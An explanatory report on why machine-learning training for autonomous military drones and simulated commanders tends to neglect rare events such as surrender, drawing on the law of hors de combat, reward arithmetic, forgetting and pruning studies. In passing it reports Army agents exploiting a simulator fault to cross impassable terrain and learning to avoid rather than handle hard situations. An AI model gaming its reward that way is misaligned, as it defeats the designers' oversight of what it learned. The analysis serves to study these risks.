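# Training autonomous military systems for rare, high-stakes events

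## What counts as a rare, high-stakes battlefield event, and how do machines train for combat in simulation?

An autonomous military system is a vehicle, aircraft, vessel or weapon whose software carries out some part of a mission, such as steering or recognising a target, without a person directing each step. Much of that software learns from examples or practice instead of following rules written by engineers. Armed forces run much of the practice in simulators, because a simulated fight is cheap, hurts nobody and can be repeated thousands of times. Most of what happens in those fights is routine. A rare event, also called a tail event, is unlikely to occur in an operation but has grave consequences if the system mishandles it.

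Surrender is the clearest example of a rare, high-stakes battlefield event. On 26 March 2026, Ukraine's 47th Separate Mechanized Brigade reported that four Russian infantrymen in the Sumy region had come out of cover with their hands raised in front of its drones, some of which were heavy bombers (Dagens, *Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukraine's drone forces without a single shot*). Human operators were flying the drones, and the brigade took the men prisoner. A learned program in the operators' place would have had to recognize from a moving camera that the men had been lawful targets a moment earlier but no longer were.

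It would have had little to learn from. Dagens also reports that, according to Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered in winter 2026 after encounters with drone units. President Zelensky, quoted in Philenews' *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* (a Cypriot report that draws on CNN), counted over 22,000 missions by drones and robots in three months. These figures cover different units and probably different weeks, so 100 in 22,000, or under half of one per cent, is only a rough scale and not a true rate. The share among all drone flights must be far smaller, since Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) says the two sides have deployed millions of drones.

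### The law on surrender

Killing or wounding a combatant who has laid down his arms and surrendered is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, according to guidance on surrender from DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on the governance of armed forces. The underlying rule is Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself. The protection lasts only while he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape.

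The article protects anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat and anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. An attacker who fails to notice raised hands therefore has no excuse if he should have noticed them. The drafters had human soldiers in mind, and the treaty does not settle what "in the circumstances" means when the only observer is a small camera and a computer.

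States that never ratified the protocol still have a similar duty. The International Review of the Red Cross' *Customary law* (2005) includes ICRC lawyer Jean-Marie Henckaerts' list of the rules that general state practice makes binding on every party to a conflict, whatever treaties it has signed. Rule 47 forbids attacks on persons "recognized as hors de combat", adds the shipwrecked to the wounded and the sick, and applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. It omits the treaty's words "should be recognized", so on its face it is slightly narrower.

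### Why combat footage holds few examples

The obvious source of examples is footage from the war itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone whose recogniser draws on hours of combat footage and picks out vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. These fill the footage because they are targets, and pilots point cameras at targets. Surrenders are recorded mostly by accident. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using its live video, also stops transmitting when it explodes. If a man raised his hands in the last second, the recording ends before anyone can tell what he was doing.

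Clips that do survive can be hard to label. Aktuálně.cz's *Rusové zaútočili na vlastního vojáka. Chtěl se vzdát* describes a video in which a Russian soldier climbs out of a shelter with his hands up, waving a white cloth, before an FPV drone wounds him. Ukraine's 42nd Separate Mechanized Brigade says the drone was Russian and the soldier was trying to surrender, but the circumstances have not been independently confirmed. Anyone preparing that clip for training would have to record whose drone it was and whether its pilot saw the cloth, and the footage alone may not show either.

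*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes recognising protected symbols and places, basic signs of surrender and possibly persons hors de combat as problems that "range from easy to difficult, but not impossible". It gives the example of a standard object detector finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is one of the easier problems because a red cross is a fixed shape, painted to be seen. Surrender is harder to recognise because it happens over several seconds, perhaps in smoke, and its meaning depends on what the person does next.

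*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposed labelling the many combat videos on the internet to build a dataset with a wide range of situations and balanced classes, then training a program on it to make a simple two-way classification. It also proposed reversing the task, so that the program would learn to recognise people taking an active part in fighting and exclude everyone else. This is attractive because fighting is common in the footage and surrender is not. But a soldier who is hiding or reloading may show no sign of fighting, and an army would have to accept that the program spares him.

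### How classifiers and policies learn

Such a program is a classifier, which takes an image and returns a category. It is trained by supervised learning, which *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) defines as training on data where each input comes with the correct output, or label. People label thousands of images "tank", "truck" or "civilian car". The program predicts a label for each image, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error on similar images. After many passes through the images, the engineers test the classifier on others they had set aside. They usually pick those test images at random from the same collection, so any situation missing from the collection is also missing from the test.

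Besides recognising things, a system needs a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into what it does about them. Engineers can train a policy by reinforcement learning. By the same paper's definition, this means that the program relies on feedback its actions bring from the environment. For combat, the environment is generally a simulator, a program that computes how vehicles move, what their sensors pick up and how the other actors behave.

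Training starts from a scenario, which specifies a place, the actors in it, the conditions and the ways the situation may develop. An example is a night patrol along a tree line in light rain, with two enemy vehicles. One run of a scenario from start to finish is an episode. At each moment of the episode, the simulator gives the policy an observation, such as a synthetic camera image together with height and speed, and the policy returns an action, such as turning left or holding fire. The simulator then works out the result and issues a reward, a number that the designers have tied to outcomes they want or do not want. When the episode ends, the algorithm adds up the rewards and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high totals more likely. Training may repeat this for millions of episodes.

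The quantity that this process pushes upward is the expected return: the average total reward over all the episodes that could occur, each weighted by its probability. If episode *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and total reward *R*ᵢ, then

expected return = *p*₁*R*₁ + *p*₂*R*₂ + *p*₃*R*₃ + …

In an invented example of this weighting, a patrol drone earns 1 point for handling an ordinary patrol well and loses 100 points for firing on a surrendering soldier, and one patrol in 10,000 contains a surrender. A policy that handles every ordinary patrol perfectly but fires at every surrender has an expected return of 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−100) = 0.9899. A policy that also spares every surrendering soldier, earning 1 point each time, has an expected return of 1. Because the worst failure in the example lowers the expected return by only about one per cent, training can neglect such an event and produce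 a policy with no adequate response to it.

In statistics, the "tail" is the thin strip at the edge of a distribution graph, where the uncommon events lie. Unlike the tail of a real war, a simulator's tail contains only events that its builders made possible. If they haven't written a way for simulated soldiers to surrender, the probability of a surrender is exactly zero, however long the training runs.

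### Five kinds of rare event

Surrender is one of several behaviours or conditions that take away the right to attack a person. The wounded are also protected, and they may be harder for a machine to recognise, because an unconscious man gives no signal. In a thermal image, he and a sniper lying prone both appear as a warm shape on the ground.

Mistaken identity is the reverse error, in which an object resembles a lawful target but never was one. The standard example is a friendly aircraft whose track looks like an incoming missile's. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied and American aircraft in Iraq.

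With a false warning, there is no object at all. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack, and fighters took off. Within minutes, officers had checked the warning satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from an exercise scenario had got into the live warning system. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported one American launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he doubted the new system, and ground radar had picked up nothing. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made the satellites' software mistake it for rocket exhaust. In both cases, people recognised the false alarm using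 evidence from outside the system that had raised it.

A fourth group consists of unusual physical or electronic conditions. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert describes one such case, in which a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres on its own develops a system error on the way and becomes a threat to friendly troops or civilians. Jamming alone does not qualify, since it happens every day in Ukraine.

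The last group is new forms of enemy deception. The 1977 protocol permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but prohibits perfidy, which includes killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender. A decoy design that is new to every recognition system is therefore lawful and worth building. Unlike a freak reflection off a cloud, a deception becomes more common once an enemy finds that it works on a machine.

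These groups describe what happens on the battlefield, but how foreseeable an event is matters just as much for designing the training. Surrender is rare but well known, so a team can write a scenario for it.

Other events are rare combinations of ordinary conditions, such as low sun, wet ground, a damaged sensor and a civilian truck on a military road. If each is present one time in twenty, independently of the others, the chance of all four occurring together is one in 160,000. Ten conditions with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations, too many for any team to write out by hand.

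Nobody can write a scenario for an event that nobody has foreseen. Whether an event counts as unforeseen depends on who is judging and when. The alignment of sun, cloud and satellite in 1983 combined ordinary things, but the system's designers had not foreseen it. Afterwards it was a known problem that they could include in a test.

### How much autonomy is in use in 2026

Most of the drones in Ukraine still have a pilot, but software that handles the end of the flight has spread. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, that takes over for the last 500 metres, and NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use it. NPR's reporters watched a test outside Kyiv with no explosive on board. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, the system locked on, and the drone flew itself to the car after the pilot let go of the stick.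 The company's test chief told the reporters that humans always select the target and that safeguards keep the drones under control, but those claims go beyond what they saw in the test.

Salon reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian FPV drone lost its link in combat and guided itself onto a probable Russian tank that its operator had already chosen. The Russian V2U, reportedly fielded in early 2025, seems able to select and engage targets after launch with no operator. The evidence comes from Ukrainian analysis of wreckage, which found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software and, in examples recovered in late 2025, no equipment for communicating with an operator. These findings show what the drone could do but are weaker evidence of what any particular drone did in an attack. Salon also reports a July 2026 attack that killed three civilians, in which Russian operators chose a petrol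 station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area and the drone's software picked the aim point.

There are no reliable counts of such drones, but according to Salon they are a small percentage of the total. The specialists UNN interviewed do not expect human operators to disappear soon. One of them, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman, says the software compares camera images with preloaded examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would. These accounts concern image recognition and guidance, and do not show that any fielded drone fights using a policy trained by trial and reward.

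A rare event can occur even when an operator chooses the target and the drone steers itself only on the final approach. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In that time, the crew of a targeted vehicle can open a hatch and put up their hands to surrender. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can neither see them nor call off the drone.

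## How does ordinary training lose rare events?

In the patrol example above, the drone lost nothing by sparing surrendering soldiers, so the policy that spared them still scored best, though only by one per cent. In practice, caution usually takes time or fuel, so the highest-scoring policy may mishandle the event. This is one of six ways ordinary training loses rare events. Some of the others happen before the policy has learned anything, and some after it has learned the right response.

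### The event never comes up

If each episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a surrender, a training run of 10,000 episodes has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of containing none. An engineer would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one.

One surrender in training may not be enough either. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to try a good response before the reward can reinforce it. A penalty for shooting makes shooting less likely, but it doesn't teach the drone to break off, circle and alert an operator. If surrenders occur once in 10,000 episodes and an untrained policy happens to produce that sequence in one surrender out of a hundred, it succeeds once in a million episodes, and a run of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing a success.

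A network gives an answer even in situations that were absent from its training data. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026), a paper for non-technical readers in the military, illustrates this with a curve fitted through eleven points. The curve follows the true function well where the points are close together, but a flexible network could swing widely between two neighbouring points that are far apart, because no data constrain it there. The network still returns a value in that gap, with no sign that the value is a guess.

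### The event comes up but is outweighed

Suppose that a fast patrol policy earns 1 point in every episode but loses 100 points whenever the one-in-10,000 event occurs. Its expected return is

1 − 0.0001 × 100 = 0.99.

A careful policy flies more slowly, handles the event properly and earns 0.98 in every episode, so training that maximises expected return picks the fast policy. If the loss is *L*, the fast policy averages 1 − 0.0001*L*, which falls below 0.98 only when *L* exceeds 200.

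The fault lies in the objective, the quantity that the designers chose to maximise, rather than in the learning algorithm. An algorithm that knew every probability and reward exactly and had unlimited computing power would calculate 0.99 for the fast policy and 0.98 for the careful one, and would choose the fast policy every time. A less capable algorithm might end up with the careful policy by accident, but its designers would count that as a failure to learn. Improving the algorithm therefore only makes it more certain to choose the fast policy.

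The break-even loss equals the cost of caution per episode divided by the probability of the event, or 0.02 ÷ 0.0001 = 200. It therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows well. Designers who set the loss at 300 would get the careful policy if the event occurred once in 10,000 episodes, but the fast policy if it occurred once in 20,000, because the break-even loss would then be 400.

If the rare event is damage to equipment, it is reasonable to count it as only as bad as losing 100 ordinary patrols and accept the fast policy, since armies accept such losses all the time. This reasoning fits surrender badly, because Article 41 prohibits the attack outright, however many patrols succeed. Designers can raise the loss assigned to the event, or they can stop maximising the plain average, for instance by scoring a policy on its worst episodes.

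Raising the loss does not fix the sampling problem. With a loss of 300, the fast policy's true average is 0.97, below the careful policy's 0.98. But about nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes contain no event, and in those batches the fast policy averages 1. An engineer comparing the two policies on one such batch would probably pick the fast policy by mistake.

### The US Army's artificial commanders

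*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), a study by the US Army's research laboratory, shows how such trade-offs enter a military reward. The researchers trained "artificial commanders" to direct a brigade-sized attack called TigerClaw. A Blue force had to cross a wadi, a dry riverbed with few crossing points, and defeat a Red force on the other side.

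They built two versions of the scenario. The first ran in a modified copy of the video game *StarCraft II*, with military symbols for icons and weapon ranges and speeds adjusted to resemble those of real units. The policy gained 10 points for crossing the wadi or destroying a Red unit, and lost 10 for retreating or losing a Blue unit. After 8,000 simulated battles against the game's built-in opponent, it scored slightly better than a human player and lost fewer Blue units, though the human had played only ten battles.

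The second version ran in OpSim, a military planning simulator, where 39 parallel workers generated 212,000 battles in 44 hours. Over 100 test battles, the trained commander lost about 0.4 Blue units on average, compared with about 4 for a rule-based commander that military experts wrote. Red losses were 8.4 with the trained commander and 5.4 with the rule-based one.

Goecks and colleagues also warn that trained policies will sacrifice units when this raises the final reward, which a human commander might not accept. They do not report measuring such sacrifices, and the casualties they did measure fell. Still, their reward values allow such trades. In the *StarCraft II* version, a policy that loses one unit to destroy two gains 10 points overall. In OpSim, the policy loses 1 point for each friendly unit destroyed and, at each time step, 0.01 points for every kilometre from the goal. Reaching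 the goal ten steps sooner from ten kilometres away therefore makes up for losing one friendly unit. The researchers had penalised losses to discourage sacrifice, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals.

Their early agents also exploited a simulator fault that let armoured vehicles cross supposedly impassable terrain. Training scores often don't reveal this kind of exploit, and the researchers recommend using visual tools to inspect the finished policy's behaviour. A fault that affects only a rare event would presumably be even harder to spot, since few of the battles people watch would include that event.

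Neither version tested rare events. An event that occurs in one battle in 10,000 would have had a 45% chance of being absent from 8,000 battles, and would have occurred about 21 times in 212,000. Surrender could not occur at all, because OpSim's list of actions covers things like firing, moving and calling for fire, and its list of observations has no entry for a unit giving up. Its reward increases with every enemy unit destroyed. The study is five years old, and it is better evidence of how designers write such rewards than of what trained commanders can do in 2026.

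### Does machine learning favour the likeliest answer?

Stadelmann and colleagues explain more generally that unusual cases go wrong because machine-learning models output "the most likely predictions" given their training data. In one of their examples, a language model was asked about a surgeon "who is the boy's father" and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to a well-known riddle that leaves the surgeon's sex unstated. The internet has so many copies of the riddle that the model gave its answer despite the plain wording of the question.

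Their claim holds for an ordinary classifier that reports only its top label. Suppose it gives a 20% probability that the man in the image is surrendering and an 80% probability that he is fighting. It reports "fighting", but engineers can still use the 20%. If shooting a surrendering man is 100 times as bad as sparing a fighter, the drone should hold fire whenever the probability of surrender is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. This rule requires no retraining, but it needs a reliable probability, which is hard to get for events that were rare in the classifier's training data.

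Engineers can also change what the classifier learns by changing its loss, the formula that measures its errors in training. If they count each error on a surrender image 100 times, an image that would have received a 1% probability of surrender receives about 50%. The classifier then no longer favours the most likely label, because errors on surrender images carry more weight than other errors.

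Programs that predict a quantity, such as a vehicle's position in ten seconds, are usually trained to minimise the squared error. The prediction that minimises it is the average outcome, which is also the most likely outcome when the possibilities cluster around one value. But at a fork where half the vehicles turn left and half turn right, the average lies in the field between the two roads, where few vehicles go.

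A policy trained by reward depends on likelihood only through the average reward. In the patrol example, raising the loss from 100 to 300 changes the best policy from fast to careful, even though the event is no more likely. The claim is a good warning about image recognisers trained in the standard way, as the Ukrainian recognisers described earlier appear to be. But it is too broad as a description of machine learning, and it makes the neglect of rare events sound more inevitable than it is.

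### The policy steers clear of the event

A policy can reduce its losses from an event by learning to handle it or by avoiding the places where it happens. Avoidance is often easier to learn. If surrenders in a simulator happen near trenches, a patrol drone may learn to avoid trenches. If it then visits them a hundredth as often, surrenders that used to occur once in 10,000 episodes will occur once in a million, and the policy will have almost no chance to practise handling them.

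Avoidance can look like success in the simulator, and sometimes it is, because a drone that never approaches a surrendering man can't harm him. But it fails when wind or an order takes the drone to a trench anyway.

The artificial commander in OpSim learned a strategy like this. It fought with its strongest armoured units and kept vulnerable ones away from the enemy. This saved lives in the simulation, but it must also have meant that the commander had to withdraw a vulnerable unit under fire in fewer battles. The researchers did not test how it would handle that situation.

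*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) provides closer evidence from NetHack, a video game set in a dungeon whose layout changes every time. The researchers started with a network that had learned by imitating an expert program, then fine-tuned it by training it further with rewards. One branch of the dungeon contains Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Solving it brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that matters later in the game. During fine-tuning, the network turned to strategies that brought rewards sooner and lost its ability to solve the puzzle. The match with the patrol drone is only partial, because Sokoban, unlike a surrender, has no penalty to avoid.

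### Later training erases the skill

That network had already learned the skill, and researchers call losing it catastrophic forgetting. A network stores all its behaviour in the same set of internal numbers, called weights, so an adjustment that improves its response to a common situation can worsen its response to another. Training corrects the damage only if the other situation keeps coming up, because it uses the network's errors in that situation to readjust the weights.

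Training can lose rare events even when they carry large rewards. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) describes agents that first copied human-style demonstrations of a long task and then learned by reward. During reward learning, they got better at the early steps but completed the later ones significantly less often, although rewards rose exponentially towards the end of the task. Because the agents rarely reached the later steps, most updates came from the early ones and overwrote what the demonstrations had taught.

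Wołczyk and colleagues measured the same effect on a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The policy had been pre-trained on the last two tasks. During fine-tuning it had to learn the first two before it could reach the others, and after 100,000 training steps its success rate on the final task had fallen to zero. At that point it still assigned high probability to some of the correct actions, so partial forgetting was enough to make it fail the task. The pre-trained policy ended up hardly better than one trained from scratch.

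With rehearsal, which trains the policy to keep matching its old behaviour on stored examples, the policy completed all four tasks 80% of the time. In NetHack, a related method that compared the old and new policies only in situations the new policy was currently meeting raised the score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. But it did not preserve the Sokoban skill well, because early in training the agent never got as far as the puzzle. Rehearsal from the expert's recorded games did preserve it. Training on ordinary patrols is therefore a poor way to maintain a drone's response to surrender, and its developers need to store examples of surrenders and replay them during training.

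Recent papers disagree about how serious forgetting is in large models. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own fresh attempts, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. Its experiments include a robot model with seven billion weights learning to pick up a can. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, reply that the evidence that reinforcement learning resists forgetting comes largely from outdated or uniform tests. On a newer and more varied set of reasoning tasks with images, they found that standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting. They blame a common safeguard that penalises a model for drifting from its earlier behaviour but checks for drift only on the current task. The Sokoban results showed much the same weakness.

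The most encouraging finding for robots involves large models that turn images and instructions into movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concludes that strong pre-training and a small amount of replayed data may be enough to keep these models from forgetting earlier tasks, without complicated algorithms. In *CRoSS* (2026), by contrast, simulated robots could learn every task separately but grew steadily less accurate when they learned the tasks in sequence. In *CIDER* (2026), a real robot was trained on six tasks in turn, and two standard methods of training on each new task's data failed to preserve its earlier skills.

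In *ACCRUE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the last 20 to 100 practice episodes from each finished assembly task and trained the robot's policy to continue matching its old actions in them. On real robots, success on earlier tasks stayed at about 97% on average. The researchers did not use the stored episodes to re-estimate the value of different actions, because so few episodes might give unreliable estimates.

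All of these robot experiments were easier in one respect than a battlefield, because the earlier tasks were complete tasks that the robots had practised thoroughly. In *ACCRUE*, the system also had the start and end points of each task. A surrender lasts only a few seconds within an ordinary patrol. A random sample of 100 patrols would include a surrender about 1% of the time, so a small store of old episodes helps only if someone has chosen which episodes to keep.

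### Shrinking the network damages uncommon cases

A network that fits on a laboratory computer may be too big or too slow for a drone. Engineers can shrink it by pruning, which sets some of its weights to zero, or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Both usually have little effect on overall accuracy.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the change in each class's accuracy with the change in overall accuracy, which can hide differences between classes.

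| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| Weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers | 76.46% | 119 |

Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. At a 5% significance threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear significant by chance alone, so the evidence that 8-bit storage harms some classes more than others is much weaker than the evidence for heavy pruning. Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to poor images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 40% relative to the unpruned network on pictures with one kind of camera noise, and by about 8% on pictures with altered brightness.

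ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so those figures don't show that rare classes suffer most. Better evidence comes from *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023), in which Holste, Jiang and colleagues pruned networks trained to recognise diseases in two collections of chest X-rays. Average performance did not drop significantly until 60% to 65% of the weights had been removed, but performance on rare diseases generally fell earlier than on common ones. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the amount of pruning it could withstand was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

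In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with four pruning methods on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The most common X-ray label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With every method, performance on the rarer classes tended to deteriorate sooner and further. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that a network builds many overlapping ways of recognising a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so a pruning rule applied across the whole network is more likely to remove weights critical for the rare one.

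SNIP, a method that keeps the weights to which the training error is most sensitive, did the least damage. But the networks pruned by SNIP were trained further after pruning, and those pruned by deleting the smallest weights were not, so some of SNIP's advantage may come from the extra training.

None of this work used military images, and the medical studies did not test quantization, so it would be rash to apply their percentages to a drone. The risk of overlooking the damage still applies, because rare events barely affect overall accuracy. If one test image in 10,000 shows a surrender, a compressed network that gets them all wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy. Engineers would have to test surrenders separately to notice.

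### Engineers discard the event as noise

Engineers remove mistakes, such as wrong labels and faulty sensor readings, from raw data because these spoil training. A common sign of a mistake is that a record looks different from the others, but records of rare events look different too. A friendly aircraft whose identification signal has failed may look like a corrupted radar track. In a drone video, the person preparing the data is most likely to reject the last, blurred frames, in which a man may be raising his hands.

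Hooker and colleagues give some idea of how many such odd records are mislabelled. They asked 85 people to examine a sample of the images on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. A filter that removed every image of this kind would therefore remove about four adequately labelled images for each one with a bad label. Many of the images were simply difficult, with several objects in view or a subject that closely resembled something else.

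The filter would also appear to work, because leaving these images out of the test raised the unpruned network's accuracy from 76.75% to 81.20% without any change to the network. The researchers suggest sending such images to a person for inspection instead.

Data can also lose outliers in less obvious ways. Artificially generated training images may contain fewer unusual cases than the real images they are based on. Some reinforcement-learning programs clip rewards to a range such as −1 to +1, because very large values make training unstable. In the patrol example, clipping turns the loss of 100 into a loss of 1, which raises the fast policy's expected return from 0.99 to 0.9999. If an engineer later raises the loss to 300, the system's behaviour will not change until someone finds and removes the clipping code.

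## Must a machine be able to handle rare events at all?

It matters that training loses rare events only if the machine has to deal with them itself. An army could instead keep the machine away from them or leave them to people. The argument that the machine needs the ability runs as follows:

1. Rare events cause a large share of the harm in an operation, or decide its outcome.
2. A machine may meet such an event when no person can step in.
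3. If the machine has not learned a response and nobody has built one in, it will have none.
4. So rare events must be part of what the machine can do.

There is good reason to accept the third premise, because a network that was never trained on a surrender can only guess how to respond to one. But the conclusion also requires the seldom-stated premise that no other arrangement can keep the machine away from the event or catch its mistake.

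### When one missed event decides a war

In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) argue that software that helps to command a whole theatre of war must be able to handle rare events. Their main example is the outbreak of war between states. Software that misses it exposes its own side to a surprise attack, and the enemy will be trying to make the surprise as large as possible. They ask whether a command system should automate decisions about deadly force on a prediction with 99% confidence if the other 1% could have irreversible strategic consequences. Even if the 99% is accurate, the chance of at least one error in 100 independent decisions is about 63%.

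They also doubt that it is accurate. In their example, a program sorts enemy behaviour into four known categories by matching each new observation to the most similar group of past ones. If the enemy does something new, the program still puts it in one of the four. Regular retraining doesn't fix this, because the program can keep updating a wrong picture without any sign of the error.

No data exist for future wars, so Simpson and colleagues see artificial data as the only realistic way to train for them. People can write such data by hand, alter real records or generate them in a simulator. All three methods have limits. A detailed simulation is hard to validate and prepares the software for a narrow set of situations, while a more abstract one builds in its makers' assumptions about how the enemy will fight. Simpson and colleagues therefore suggest a "chaos team" that looks for extreme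 scenarios in which the software fails. The developers would then work out what the software should have done and retrain it.

They tested none of this. Besides retraining, they propose not giving software control of the functions most exposed to rare catastrophes. They would consider giving a machine full control of the defense against a volley of hypersonic missiles, because doing nothing would be so damaging. They would not treat approval of a hypersonic attack the same way, because that decision needs context more than speed. Their argument therefore does not require software to handle every rare event.

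### Why surrender is hard for a machine

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks whether an individual weapon must be able to recognise surrender. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not, since people can, but he expected the task to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

Part of the difficulty is perception. Finding a soldier in an image is easier than telling that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put up his hands. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that reliable object recognition from a moving system in natural light was beyond the best computer vision. That judgement is now out of date, since the Ukrainian drones described earlier can recognise and follow vehicles while flying.

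His other reason has held up better. The signs of surrender vary with the setting. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. He argues that because the two sides may not share conventions, recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, and must intend to signal this so plainly that anyone who missed it would be negligent.

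How reliably a machine must recognize surrender depends on the purpose of the rule against attacking people who surrender. If the rule is meant to reduce the evils of war, a machine is good enough once it misses no more surrenders than real soldiers do. If the rule is a duty to each surrendering person, the machine must at least match a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to check for surrender, which real soldiers often don't do. Suppose soldiers in the field miss 10% of surrenders and careful soldiers miss 3%. A machine that misses 5% would pass the first test and fail the second. Sparrow thinks one could even demand near-perfection, because a machine's perception has no obvious upper limit, but he does not settle on a standard.

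### Does the law require the ability?

*Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026) makes the argument in legal terms. It is a working paper by Giovanni Nardacci, founder of the Human Flag Association, a small Swiss campaign group. He distinguishes safeguards that a company may drop when its policy changes from those that help an army meet its existing obligations, and puts surrender recognition in the second group. He argues that if an army could have included surrender recognition and chose not to, that choice may deserve legal scrutiny and may bear on the commander's responsibility. He does not claim that the law requires any particular design.

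His argument depends on how quickly people can react and make judgments. A person needs roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds for a simple reaction to an expected signal, but may need seconds to judge whether a man is still fighting. The ship-defense systems Phalanx and SeaRAM detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds. At that speed, a person may be formally in charge without having time to assess anything, so the safeguard has to be built into the machine.

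These examples don't apply well to surrender. Phalanx and SeaRAM are mainly meant to stop incoming missiles, which cannot surrender, so their speed matters more when a friendly aircraft looks like a missile. Infantry take several seconds to surrender, and a drone can usually wait a little longer without losing much.

Nardacci says little about training. He treats the availability of labelled surrender data as one sign that recognition is feasible, and he wants auditors to test systems on surrender scenarios. Human Flag's signal specification, conditions of use and manifesto contain no claims about training. The specification, *HF SIGNAL 01* (2025), defines a surrender signal made up of a white flag or flashing white light, a tone and a digital message with the person's position. It sets the tone at 144 megahertz, a radio frequency thousands of times too high for anyone to hear. The *Manifesto*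 demands that any technology able to kill recognise a surrender signal "instantly, and without error". Nardacci asks for much less and accepts that recognition will be imperfect.

### Does optimisation remove the gambles that win battles?

Rare events also include bold decisions by one's own side. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army officer Antonio Salinas and historian David Gioe argue that software favouring high success rates may steer commanders away from such decisions. At Marathon in 490 BCE, about 10,000 Athenians and allies left high ground and charged more than 20,000 Persians, who could not use their archers and cavalry as they wished. At Little Round Top in 1863, Joshua Chamberlain had about 350 men and almost no ammunition when he ordered a bayonet charge that broke the Confederate assault. In June 1944, Eisenhower launched the Normandy landings during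 a 36-hour break in a storm, although many staff officers wanted to wait.

An algorithm that maximises expected return will take a gamble that will probably fail if the payoff is large enough. Given a gamble with a 20% chance of 100 points and a safe move with a 90% chance of 10, it takes the gamble, because the expected return is 20 points rather than 9. It would choose the safe move if the designers rewarded only the success rate or penalised losses heavily. It might also do so if the simulator left out whatever made the gamble work, such as panic in the enemy's ranks.

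The historical cases are also weaker than they look. If Chamberlain had retreated, he could have exposed the whole Union line, so a program that accounted for this risk might have chosen the charge. Eisenhower had Atlantic weather data that the Germans lacked, so D-Day is an odd example of a commander defying the data.

Salinas and Gioe concede much of this. They warn of survivorship bias, the tendency to remember the gambles that succeeded, and they list Gallipoli, Market Garden and Barbarossa among those that failed. They also accept that AI may encourage boldness by giving commanders better information. Their more convincing concern is that if an officer overrides the software's advice and loses, an inquiry may hold that against him, and other officers will learn to comply.

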